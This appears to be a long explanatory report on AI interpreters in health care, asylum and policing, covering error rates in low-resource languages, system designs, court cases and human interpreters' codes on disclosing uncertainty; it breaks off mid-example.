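# Should AI interpreters disclose their uncertainty in high-stakes, low-resource languages?

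## What an AI interpreter does and what it can be unsure about

An AI interpreter translates speech or text during an exchange between people who do not share a language. A doctor asks a question in English, a tablet plays it in Vietnamese, the patient answers, and the tablet plays the answer in English. Clinics in the United States and Australia already use such systems or are testing them, and asylum authorities in Europe have started to use machine translation for parts of their procedure. Because the people relying on the system do not speak each other's language, they can rarely tell when it has made a mistake. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, even fluent output can contain errors that non-speakers cannot detect when the language has little training data. These hidden errors are the reason for proposing that the system signal when it is unsure.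 How it could do that depends on how it works and what it is unsure about.

### Interpreting and translation

Translation deals with writing and interpreting with live speech. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a report for the California Health Care Foundation, points out that translators can prepare and correct a leaflet in advance, while interpreting leaves no time for review. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, for instance, an AI tool drafts discharge summaries in Spanish, and the hospital's interpreters check each one before a family receives it. Nobody can do the same for a sentence that the patient hears a second after the doctor speaks. One start-up that Haynes describes, Opalite, lets staff watch renderings and correct them as they appear, but this requires someone who speaks both languages, and clinics usually want the system because they are short of such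 people.

Some uses combine written translation with a live procedure. Since 12 June 2026, the Dutch immigration service, the IND, has had asylum applicants fill in questionnaires on a tablet in their own language, and software translates the answers. According to IND's *Frequently asked questions for interpreters and translators* (2026), a human interpreter still attends the main interview. The questionnaire raises much the same problem as speech does, because an official acts on the software's translation during the procedure. One advantage over speech is that the original answers stay on file, so someone can check them later.

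### Two designs

Most speech translation systems have been cascades, or chains of separate parts. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a translation model translates that text into the other language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) describes the trade-offs. Developers can train each part separately on whatever data exist for it, but the translation can be no better than the transcript, two models running in sequence take longer than one, and the transcript drops whatever the voice conveyed beyond the words.

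The chain can also lose the uncertainty that an interpreter would need to disclose. Suppose the recogniser rates "fifteen" and "fifty" as almost equally likely and chooses "fifty". Unless the engineers built a way to pass the uncertainty along, the translation model receives only a sentence about fifty tablets and can produce a translation that seems certain.

The alternative is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. OpenAI released one in May 2026. OpenAI's *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate* (2026) explains that it starts translating while the person is still talking and emits the result in pieces of a fifth of a second. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* introduces an equivalent that also speaks without waiting for the end of a turn. Speed is much of the attraction, since Google Research's *Real-time speech-to-speech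 translation* puts the lag of earlier systems at four to five seconds. But once a system has played the first half of a sentence, it cannot take it back if the second half shows that the translation was wrong.

Neither design is clearly better. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,248 combinations of model and language. The designs differed by more than 30% on how natural the voice sounded and how well it matched the speaker, but only by a few points on translation quality. All ten non-English languages were well-resourced ones, such as Spanish and Japanese. The gaps were far wider in *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which tested Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Bilingual raters scored spoken translations into English out of 100, and a chain averaged 66 while an older single model averaged 31. A hybrid, in which a large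 audio model translated speech straight into text and a second model read it out, averaged 88. The single model probably scored low more because of its language coverage than its design. It didn't support Hausa, so the researchers had to use its Arabic setting instead.

The two designs are also less distinct than they look in diagrams. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that large language models with speech input often behave like a hidden chain, working from something close to an internal transcript. A real chain produces a transcript that people can read, so a clinician's screen can show the patient the words that the system took her to have said. With OpenAI's single model, developers have to switch on a second model to get a source transcript, and that transcript may not match how the translating model interpreted the same audio.

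### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or recorded speech for training AI systems, however many people speak it. Researchers use the label loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found definitions based on politics and money, human and digital resources, existing data and linguistic knowledge, and how much say a community has over the technology built for its language. Massoud and Ahmadi's *ABAQUS* (2026) counted 1,073 languages that research papers had called low-resource or something similar. The number of speakers per language ranged from a few hundred to over a billion.

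Massoud and Ahmadi replaced the label with a number, scoring 8,168 languages from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of six things: how many AI models, text collections and benchmarks include the language, how much parallel text it has (the same sentences in two languages), and how many grammars and dictionaries describe it. 73.6% of the languages score below 10, and more than half of those score zero. Only 2.4% score above 50. These scores may overstate the resources available for interpreting. A language's score rises when a model's makers list it, even if the model performs poorly in it. Nearly all of the index's sources are also text collections and text models, and a language can have a fair amount of writing online but hardly any recorded conversation.

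The number of speakers does not determine whether a language is low-resource, because data build up where people write, publish and record in a language and where someone pays for the work. Finnish has about five million speakers, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) uses it as an example of a small language that is not low-resource. Nigerian Pidgin has more than 121 million speakers by Maltais and colleagues' count, which puts it among the twenty most spoken languages in the world, but NLLB-200, a widely used translation model that covers some 200 languages, does not support it.

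An AI interpreter may handle one dialect of a language better than another. About 94 million people speak Hausa across West and Central Africa, but Maltais and colleagues made all their Hausa recordings in one Nigerian city, Kano, in the local dialect. A good score on those recordings is evidence that an interpreter handles Kano Hausa well, but much weaker evidence that it will do so for a patient from Niger. Arabic has the same problem on a larger scale. Massoud and Ahmadi place it among the twenty best-resourced languages but note that many of its dialects are low-resource. Even if a product page accurately says that an interpreter supports Arabic, a hospital may still know little about how well it handles a particular patient's dialect.

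### Whose doubt is it?

Suppose an asylum seeker says, in her own language, "I think it was March." The "I think" is hers. It is part of the message, and the interpreter has to carry it over. This is the speaker's doubt. Now suppose the line crackled and the month could have been March or May. That is the interpreter's doubt: uncertainty about whether the rendering is right. In a machine it has a fairly concrete meaning. The model assigns probabilities to candidate words, and here the top two came out close together. (How well such probabilities match real error rates is the matter of calibration.)

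In a live exchange, it is easy to confuse the system's doubt with the speaker's. Interpreters normally render speech in the first person, so the official hears "I arrived in March" and not "she says she arrived in March". If the system adds its own uncertainty to the sentence, the official hears "I think I arrived in March" and will reasonably conclude that the woman is unsure of her dates. If another document gives a firm date, her credibility may suffer because of noise on the line. The system can also make the opposite mistake by dropping her "I think" to produce a cleaner sentence, so that the official hears her guess as a definite statement.

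Recent products make listeners more likely to mistake the machine's uncertainty for the speaker's, because their output resembles the speaker's own voice. OpenAI's model follows the speaker's general tone, pitch and manner, and Google describes its model as preserving intonation, pacing and pitch. This is an improvement for a conference or a video call, but in an asylum interview, any hedge from the machine would sound as if it came from the applicant. A system that discloses its uncertainty needs to signal it separately from the speaker's voice, for example with a different voice, a tone or a message on a screen.

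Speakers also express doubt without words, through a pause or a trailing voice. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) notes that a chain cannot preserve emphasis or meaningful breaks, because the transcript does not contain them. Single models seem to do only slightly better so far. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that current speech models retain such features internally but fail to use them. The Lowy Institute article states that AI cannot detect hesitation at all, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Losing these cues is a practical worry either way, because asylum officials often treat hesitation as significant.

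### Where the interpreter's doubt comes from

An AI interpreter can be unsure because the speech was unclear. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* warns developers that loud background chatter or people talking over each other can make the translation ambiguous. For example, if a son talks over his mother while she is giving her dose, the recording could fit either "fifteen" or "fifty". This is easy to fix, since someone can ask her to repeat the dose.

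At other times every word is clear but the sentence has two readings. Yorùbá uses one pronoun, *ó*, for "he" and "she". When a patient says that *ó* gave her the tablets, an interpreter translating into English has to pick one or avoid the pronoun. Better audio would not help, because only the patient knows who it was. Chains can also create ambiguity that the speech did not contain. Yorùbá distinguishes words by tone, so that *ọkọ* is a husband, *ọkọ́* a hoe and *ọkọ̀* a vehicle. A transcript that leaves out the tone marks spells all three the same way, and the translation model has to pick a meaning without the tones that distinguished them in speech.

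The third source of uncertainty is that the system handles the language poorly. Maltais and colleagues found that SeamlessM4T, the older single model in their tests, left a considerable part of its output in the source language. A listener would notice that at once, but a fluent sentence with the wrong verb is harder to catch, and asking the speaker to repeat herself will probably produce the same error. This kind of uncertainty calls for a human interpreter. It is also the kind a system is most likely to miss, since a model with too little data to translate a language well may also have too little to estimate how accurate its translations are.

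### Three forms of disclosure

A use notice states that an AI system is doing the interpreting. A general warning states that the system may make mistakes, or that it often does in this language or setting. An utterance flag marks a particular word, sentence or turn as possibly wrong.

The first two forms need no confidence estimate. A hospital can write them once, have a human translate them and play them before every conversation. Haynes recommends that advocates press for disclosure and patient-facing disclaimers, which most naturally covers these two forms. An utterance flag is much more demanding, because the system has to identify doubtful sentences while people are talking. It also differs from a risk flag. Opalite sorts content by sensitivity and sends medium- and high-risk content to human reviewers. This is a sensible precaution, but it flags a cancer diagnosis even if the system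 translated it perfectly, and misses a garbled appointment time.

Who receives the signal matters as much as its form. The professional can usually act on it by rephrasing, asking again or calling a human interpreter. The person being interpreted for is often the only one who knows what she meant, so she is well placed to correct a mistake. But she has to understand the flag, which must be in the language the system handles poorly. Phrases that a human speaker recorded in advance would avoid this problem for simple messages ("please say that again"), but not for explaining which word is in doubt.

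The third recipient is the written record, which serves people who were not in the room, such as a judge on appeal or the next doctor. The Dutch procedure partly provides for this. IND stores the applicant's original answers, and if anyone doubts a translation, an interpreter can join by telephone and make the final judgement. IND does not explain how an official who cannot read the original answers would come to doubt the translation.

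### Where such systems are in use

Health care is furthest along in adopting AI interpreters. No Barrier, an American start-up, told Haynes or stated in its own materials that more than 150 sites in 12 states use its interpreter. Another American start-up, Lexi, was in early clinics and pilots when Haynes wrote in March. *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that by October the interpreting company Equiti had bought Lexi to combine its AI with human interpreters in more than 250 languages. Some providers don't use AI to interpret. Asian Health Services in Oakland, for example, uses it for written translation, which staff check, but leaves all interpreting to humans.

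Monash Health in Melbourne is testing an AI translation tool with the software company Heidi in real consultations, Lagonsin (2026) reported in June in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*. The tool starts with ten commonly spoken languages, and professional interpreters remain for complex or sensitive care, according to Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*. St James's Hospital in Dublin is looking for a similar tool. In figures from The Echo's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish make up about half of a year's interpreter bookings, and none of the four is short of data.

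Asylum authorities are more cautious about speech. In November 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the Home Office used no AI for interpreting or translation but was exploring the options (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2025). The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, invited companies to demonstrate machine interpreting tools in Malta on 2 December 2026.

Starting a trial with common languages is safer, but it leaves the hardest cases untested. Contra Costa Health in California serves speakers of Khmu and Mayan languages, among others. Its staff told Haynes about emergency and maternity patients whose languages they could not cover, even with a commercial telephone service. The AI tools on trial there draft written translations for a human to review.

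## How often AI translation errs in low-resource languages and what the errors cost

Most tests of AI translation in medicine have used written text and well-resourced languages. One of the most careful tests also included Somali, and almost every machine-translated Somali passage had an error that could affect a child's care.

### Discharge instructions in four languages

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a model built only for translation, each translated all 34 sets into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital's informatics leaders had preferred Azure to a large language model, which they feared would invent content.

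The researchers cut the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, so each language had 148 AI sections and 148 professional ones. Other professional translators scored them without knowing which were AI translations. One score measured how much an error would matter: 1 meant it harms the patient, 2 impairs care, 3 delays care, 4 has an unclear effect and 5 has no effect. Martos and colleagues counted scores from 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. In one error scored 1, parents read that they should check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding, instead of the feeding tube in the child's nose. In another, scored 2, a family read that they should expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation.

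The table gives the share of sections, and of whole instruction sets, that contained a clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sets, AI | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The kind of disclosure that would be useful depends on these error rates. In Somali, 136 of the 148 AI sections had a clinically impactful error. An accurate flag on individual utterances would have gone off in almost every section, and a hospital would learn more from a plain warning not to use this system for Somali. In Spanish, only ten sections had such an error, so a flag that found those ten would save a reviewer a lot of reading.

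The professionals made errors too, including in about a third of the Somali instruction sets and more than half of the Chinese ones. A family may wait days for a human translation and still get one with errors. But the same graders scored both versions in each language, and in Somali the average severity score was 2.4 for the machine and 4.5 for the professionals, a gap too wide to be explained by strict grading.

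The machine did worse in Chinese than in Vietnamese, even though Chinese has abundant training data. This may be because, as Martos and colleagues point out, machine translation is harder between languages with very different sentence structures. The Chinese graders may also have been stricter, since they found more errors in the professional translations too. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, cites a test with better results, in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese discharge instructions. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a sentence offers fewer chances for error than a 50-word section.

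The study tested only one model, which is no longer new, and the graders may have recognised the AI output from its style. The hospital tried to improve the system with its own translated leaflets, but this helped only in Vietnamese. It could not try this in Somali because Microsoft had not enabled the option for that language.

US rules require a human to review machine translation of this kind when accuracy is essential, but in a spoken conversation the raw output reaches a family immediately, before anyone can review it.

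### Spoken interpreting

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to patients in outpatient clinics. The passages averaged 79 words and kept the doctors' "ums" and half-finished sentences. Early in 2026, a researcher read each passage into the Google Translate app once for each of six languages, and qualified medical interpreters interpreted the original recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English. A clinician judged whether each error mattered clinically, without knowing which language had been used or whether a person or the app had interpreted the passage.

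The app got 28 of 84 renderings clinically wrong (33.3%), and the interpreters got four wrong (4.8%). Of the 14 renderings in each language, the app got two wrong in Spanish, two in Vietnamese, four in Amharic, five in Arabic, seven in Swahili and eight in Burmese. In one passage, a doctor's instruction "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who followed the second version could easily take her medicine on the wrong days.

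With 14 passages per language, a single error moves the rate by seven percentage points, so the ranking of the languages means little. The comparison also depends on the interpreters, who had completed four-week courses and held no national certification. Three of their four clinically wrong renderings came from the Amharic interpreter, who did barely better than the app. The translators may have introduced some errors when they put the renderings back into English. These limitations are still unlikely to account for the whole gap of 28 to four, especially as a researcher read aloud to the app, and such speech is easier to recognise than a doctor's from across a room.

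Feinberg and colleagues tested only the doctor's side of the conversation. Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) tested both sides in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*. Between February and April 2023, they staged an emergency visit for a child with a fever and a respiratory infection. A clinician played an English-speaking doctor, a professional interpreter played the parent, and the two spoke through Google Translate. Both actors understood both languages, so they could tell when the app made an error.

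The app displayed a transcript of the speech it recognised. When the actors saw a mistake in the transcript, the speaker repeated the sentence up to twice. Showing a transcript is a simple form of disclosure that needs no confidence estimate. The table shows the results for 109 paragraphs in each language.

| Language | Wrong at first | Noticed and corrected | Noticed, not corrected | Not noticed | Right in the end |
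|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 93.6% |
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 95.4% |
| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 94.5% |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 87.2% |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 83.5% |

The check raised accuracy from 76.1% to 93.6% in Spanish but barely helped in Mandarin, because the errors arose at different stages. A transcript can show that the app misheard a word, as when "little one" became "Italy won" in the French test, but not that it recognised every word and then translated them badly. When an Urdu-speaking parent said that her child would normally have had two or three extra wet diapers, the app transcribed the Urdu correctly but translated the amount as "between one and 2000 diapers".

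Any doctor would question a figure of 2,000 diapers, but some of the app's errors were harder to notice. It sometimes confused four and ten in Mandarin, mainly when the speaker had a Taiwanese accent or dialect. If it changed a four-day fever to a ten-day one, a doctor would have no reason to question it.

This check may work less well in a real clinic. Brandenberger and colleagues ran only one session per language, and none of the five languages is among those with the least data. The actors could also read, which some real users cannot. An asylum seeker from Brazil told the news site Context that he had dictated his application into a translation app on a tablet because he was illiterate. The translator who later helped him said the names of his city and state came out wrong. He could not have caught those errors by reading a transcript on the screen.

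### How far newer models change the picture

The newest language models translate much better than the systems in the older tests. The problem may be nearly solved for routine Spanish text. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot from January 2026, found Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable, with one case flagged over regional vocabulary. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that, across 40 languages, an AI judge preferred GPT-5.2-chat's translations to those of the older NLLB-200 model 94.8% of the time on average. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have biased the result in GPT-5.2-chat's favour, and the comparison doesn't show how often the preferred translations were wrong.

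Results for low-resource languages look much worse when researchers ask whether the translations are good enough to use. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. They scored each translation with two standard measures, BLEU and chrF++, which count the words and character sequences it shares with a human translation. They considered a system usable in a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++.

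Every well-resourced language had a usable system for translation both to and from English. Among the languages that aid groups had marked as priorities, most of them low-resource, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation out of English, and about half had one for translation into English. Kinyarwanda, Dinka, Kanuri, Nigerian Fulfulde and Eritrean Tigrinya had none in either direction. In most of these languages, Google's or Microsoft's dedicated system scored higher than the large language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also made an error that a hospital would not expect from a list of supported languages. When Bansal and colleagues asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, both models produced Sorani, a different variety of Kurdish.

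These scores probably understate the language models' quality somewhat. Correct translations score lower on BLEU and chrF++ when their wording differs from the reference, and the Gemini and Claude models tested were the small, cheap versions. Bansal and colleagues checked their thresholds with human raters for only a few languages, and only for translation into English. Even so, a system that falls well short of both thresholds is unlikely to be safe for explaining a medication dose.

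They also found that translation quality can fall. Google's chrF++ score for translating Somali into English was 58 in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 59 in 2026. Microsoft's score for English into Pashto fell from 47 to 38, then rose to 39. A hospital that tested Somali in 2023 and wrote a reassuring notice would have been misleading patients with the same notice two years later. A general warning therefore needs to be based on a new test each time the supplier updates the model.

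In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate an English passage through a chain of four languages and back into English, and an AI judge compared the result with the original. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, passed 97.0% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages but averaged 59.2% on the two low-resource chains. It passed 78.5% of the time on the African chain, which included Hausa and Amharic, and 40.0% on the South American chain, which included Quechua and Guarani. No other model averaged more than 32.0% on the low-resource chains.

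Because errors build up over five translations, a single translation would be more accurate than these figures suggest. But the passing grade was lenient. A passage needed 80 points out of 100, and the judge took off five for a major error and 25 for a critical one, so a passage could pass with four major errors. Informal language was the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 30.8% across all models and chains. That is a bad sign for interpreting, because patients usually speak informally.

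The hybrid system in Maltais and colleagues' tests did well at translating speech from three Nigerian languages into English. But a good score into English does not guarantee one in the other direction, and results differ between text and speech tests on which direction is harder. Nearly all of Bansal and colleagues' systems did better into English. In Toronto, Brandenberger and colleagues found that Google Translate did better out of English, probably because translating into English required the app to recognise the parent's speech first. It worked well with standard Mandarin and formal Arabic but less well with dialects. An asylum interview depends heavily on translation into English, since the applicant does most of the talking.

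The 2026 results show that the Somali figure of 92% is a poor estimate for the best systems now available. They give no reason to think that an AI interpreter is as reliable in Somali, Dinka or Quechua as in Spanish.

### Why the errors are hard to notice

A translation model writes its output word by word, choosing words that are likely given the source and what it has already written. If it is good at producing the target language, the result will usually read smoothly even when the meaning is wrong. Models are best at English, so when a patient or an applicant speaks a low-resource language, the doctor or official tends to get a well-formed English sentence, whether or not it matches what the person said.

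In the other direction, from English into Somali, the output can be visibly bad. Graders gave the Seattle system's Somali 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.8 for the professionals' Somali. A Somali parent would notice this immediately, but the English-speaking doctor would not. The parent still can't tell what the hospital meant to say, and may have to use the same system to complain.

Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations through voice translation, in which clinicians reported achieving their goals more than 80% of the time but were satisfied with the communication only 54% of the time. Feinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that people overestimate how well such conversations go. It could also mean that the conversations were slow and awkward but worked. Only someone who spoke both languages and checked what each side had heard could determine whether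 the clinicians had achieved their goals.

Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice because they appear among good translations, and people are less likely to question an interpreter that has been reliable so far.

### A pronoun in an asylum claim

The best-known example of a harmful error in a low-resource language comes from the US asylum system, and the evidence for it is thin. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reports the account of Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation. Mirkhail said that in 2020 she was working with a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim a US court had denied. In her interviews, the woman had described going through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people with her. Mirkhail found in the documents that an automated tool had changed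 "I" to "we".

Other accounts differ on the details. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator says the same error occurred recently in a Dari translation. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions a claim rejected "in the past year". AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* attributes the denial to a US agency and lists the immigration service as the alleged user of the tool. But the Rest of World article attributes the denial to a court and doesn't say who ran the translation.

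The accounts seem more likely to be loose retellings of a single case than reports of two similar ones. The PBS broadcast was about the Rest of World investigation and interviewed its reporter, so it offers little independent support. None of the accounts names the tool or reproduces the statement or the judge's decision. The story is plausible, since Brandenberger and colleagues also found that Google Translate got pronouns wrong in every language they tested. But it rests on a translator's description of documents that nobody else has published, so it should carry limited weight.

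A figure of 40% is often cited with this case, and it deserves even more caution. Muhammed Yaseen, another translator at Respond Crisis Translation, told Rest of World that if people relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of decisions on Afghan asylum applications to be incorrect. Ariel Koren, the organisation's founder, said in Context that one of its translators estimated that 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. Yaseen was predicting how many decisions would be wrong, while Koren was describing past cases that had run into problems. Each figure is one translator's estimate, probably the same man's, and neither is a measured error rate. A translator who is called in to repair bad translations will also see more of them than most people do.

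If Mirkhail's account is right, a wrong translation can do damage without looking wrong. "We crossed the border" is an ordinary sentence, so a reader would suspect a problem only after comparing it with the interview, and would then most naturally suspect the applicant.

### Consent at the roadside

Court rulings give firmer evidence of the consequences machine translation can have, though the available ones concern Spanish. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, in June 2018, a federal district court in Kansas excluded about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine from evidence because the driver had not validly consented to a search.

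A state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving with a suspended registration. The trooper spoke no Spanish, so he typed his questions into Google Translate and Cruz-Zamora read the translations off the laptop screen. By the trooper's account, one question was "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate rendered the first version as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which, according to the interpreters' evidence, translates back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora said something like "yeah, yeah, go" and stood by the road while the trooper searched. He later testified that he had not understood the question or known that he could refuse.

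A professional interpreter counted nine times during the stop that the man said he did not understand. But the court could not establish what he was answering when he said yes, because the car's camera recorded his replies but nobody kept what the trooper typed or what the screen displayed.

The government argued that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish can never tell whether an interpretation by an app or a person is accurate. The court rejected this argument. It thought an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a warrantless search, especially when he had other options. The year before, a Texas court had accepted similar reliance on Google Translate in a case where the officer had also asked in English and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

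A flag on uncertain utterances probably would not have helped Cruz-Zamora. An interpreter testified that the Spanish was literally correct, and a model could well have been highly confident in it. The trooper wanted to look inside something, but *buscar* means to look for something. A back-translation on his screen would have given him a chance to spot this, and a human interpreter could have asked him what he meant.

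Even obvious errors do not always stop the conversation. In *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021), a Pennsylvania appeals court reviewed another roadside search, which turned up about 39 pounds of marijuana. The trooper testified that he had no problem understanding the driver through Google Translate. But on the recording, the app left many of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned others into nonsense such as "you already see the see a bear for the girl". The trooper still asked through the app to "see" the luggage, although he had a consent form in Spanish in his vehicle. The court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence. When the person holding the device wants a particular answer, he may keep going even if the translation looks strange.

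### How an error enters the record

Both courts had recordings to work from, but most medical appointments leave only a note in the medical file, usually in the doctor's language. These notes are increasingly drafted by AI scribes, which record the consultation and summarize it. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to an interpreter's mistakes when an AI scribe is used.

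Researchers wrote five consultations in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreter errors in them. Medical students acted out the scripts, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes in August 2025. The first scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the second carried 12. Errors in the patient's words were the most likely to survive. The first scribe's notes contained eight of those ten errors and the second's contained all ten, compared with only three and two of the errors in the doctor's words. The sample was small and the interpreter in the scripts was human, but there is no obvious reason a scribe would treat a machine's mistakes differently.

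Some of the notes compounded the interpreter's errors. A patient said in Spanish that he did not hear well and sometimes had ringing in his ear. The interpreter left out the hearing loss, and one scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", turning the omission into a positive statement that a later doctor might rely on. In another script, the doctor asked about red blood or black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that he had no black stools.

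The recording included the original speech, which occasionally helped. One scribe picked up a mention of a child's wheezing from the Spanish after the interpreter had left it out. This would probably happen less often in a language such as Khmu, where the scribe may not recognise the patient's words at all and would have only the English version.

A record can also give the doctor's advice correctly but fail to show that the patient heard something different. In one scripted visit, the doctor advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote down six. If the patient then overdosed, a colleague reading the file would see the correct advice and probably conclude that the patient had ignored it.

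## What human interpreters must say when they are unsure

Human interpreters also mishear words and meet terms they do not know. Their professional codes cover when they should speak up, to whom, and how to do so without attributing to the speaker something they did not say. Much the same questions apply to AI interpreters.

### The court codes

Each American state sets its own rules for court interpreters. Several follow the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, which appeared in a 1995 guide for state courts. Its ten main rules are called canons. Canon 1 requires interpreters to interpret completely and accurately, without altering, omitting or adding anything, "and without explanation". Its commentary says they must also correct any error they discover during the proceeding. Canon 2 requires them to describe their certification, training and experience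 truthfully. The court needs this information before it appoints an interpreter, because replacing one mid-case is disruptive and expensive.

Canon 8 is the main rule on doubt. Interpreters must assess their ability "at all times" and immediately tell the appropriate judicial authority if they have any reservation about doing the job competently. They do not have to be sure that they are failing, and the commentary says they should feel "no compunction" about speaking up.

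States differ on whom interpreters should tell when they are unsure. Under South Carolina's *Rule 8. Assessing and Reporting Impediments to Performance*, amended in 2025, the interpreter tells the presiding judge. Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) also covers legal work without a judge present, such as a deposition. If a term has no equivalent in that setting, the interpreter tells the lawyers, or whoever is in charge if there are no lawyers. Washington State's *Rule 11.2. Code of Conduct for Court Interpreters* requires disclosure to the court and all parties, including the person who needs the interpreter if she is a party.

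Washington's rule also requires interpreters to deal immediately with anything that prevents accurate interpreting, such as ambiguous language, unfamiliar terms, inaudible speech, background noise or a speaker who goes too fast. Most of these problems affect a sentence or two, and the interpreter can usually solve them by asking. An interpreter's reservation about their own competence affects the whole assignment and may lead the court to find someone else. An AI interpreter would similarly need to flag individual sentences it is unsure of, and to give a general warning or defer when it handles the language badly.

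Washington has a separate rule that discourages interpreting recordings, such as emergency calls, on the spot in court. If a judge orders it anyway, the interpreter complies but states on the record that she cannot guarantee the accuracy. This one warning covers the whole interpretation because nobody can ask a recorded caller to repeat herself.

### Hospitals and asylum interviews

*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), published by the nonprofit National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, sets out 32 standards for medical interpreters in the United States. Interpreters must correct their errors and be transparent. For example, an interpreter who needs an explanation first tells everyone present, "I, the interpreter, did not understand." Before publishing the standards, the council surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people, and more than 90% approved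 of almost every standard.

NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of a draft revision of these standards, lists questions for interpreters to ask themselves, including "Am I fully confident I understand what was said?" In one scenario, a doctor tells a dying patient's family that the plan is "comfort measures only". Before interpreting this for the family, the interpreter asks whether it means stopping treatment, starting hospice care or only managing pain, so that they don't receive a vague or wrong version.

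The draft also covers an interpreter who does not know the patient's regional variety of a language. She should ask whether a more suitable interpreter is available. If not, she should continue but tell everyone that she may need to ask for clarification more often. This is a better general warning than "errors may occur" because the doctor and the patient learn what will happen next and why.

Similarly, the European Union Agency for Asylum's *Practical Guide on Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* (2024) tells interpreters to inform the interviewer immediately if they do not fully understand the applicant's dialect. If building work outside drowns out the speech, the interpreter should tell the interviewer, then interpret that remark for the applicant. The guide calls asking for clarification "a hallmark of professionalism and not of a lack of competence".

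It also covers words that are easy to translate but may mislead. For example, an applicant mentions his "brother", and the interpreter knows that people where he comes from also use the word for a close friend. She translates it as "brother" and then tells the interviewer about both meanings. Without that explanation, an official who later found no brother in the family records might conclude that the applicant had lied.

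The British Home Office's *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance* (2026) also requires interpreters to report any difficulty immediately, but says they should do so discreetly, in a private conversation where possible, and avoid discussing it in front of the claimant. Its examples of problems include audio faults, misconduct and ill health. Privacy makes sense for a complaint about an officer's behaviour, but with an audio fault it could mean that the claimant never learns that the interpreter missed part of her answer, even though she is the person who could repeat it.

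### One pronoun, step by step

Suppose a Yorùbá-speaking witness is testifying in an American court about money missing from a shop. She mentions the owner and his wife, then says that *ó*, which can mean "he" or "she", took the cash box.

If a cough keeps a court interpreter from hearing the first word of an answer, she asks the judge to have the witness repeat it. The Judicial Council of California's manual *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) has scripted wording for many such situations and instructs her to call herself "the interpreter". Otherwise "I didn't hear that" would look in the transcript like the witness's own words.

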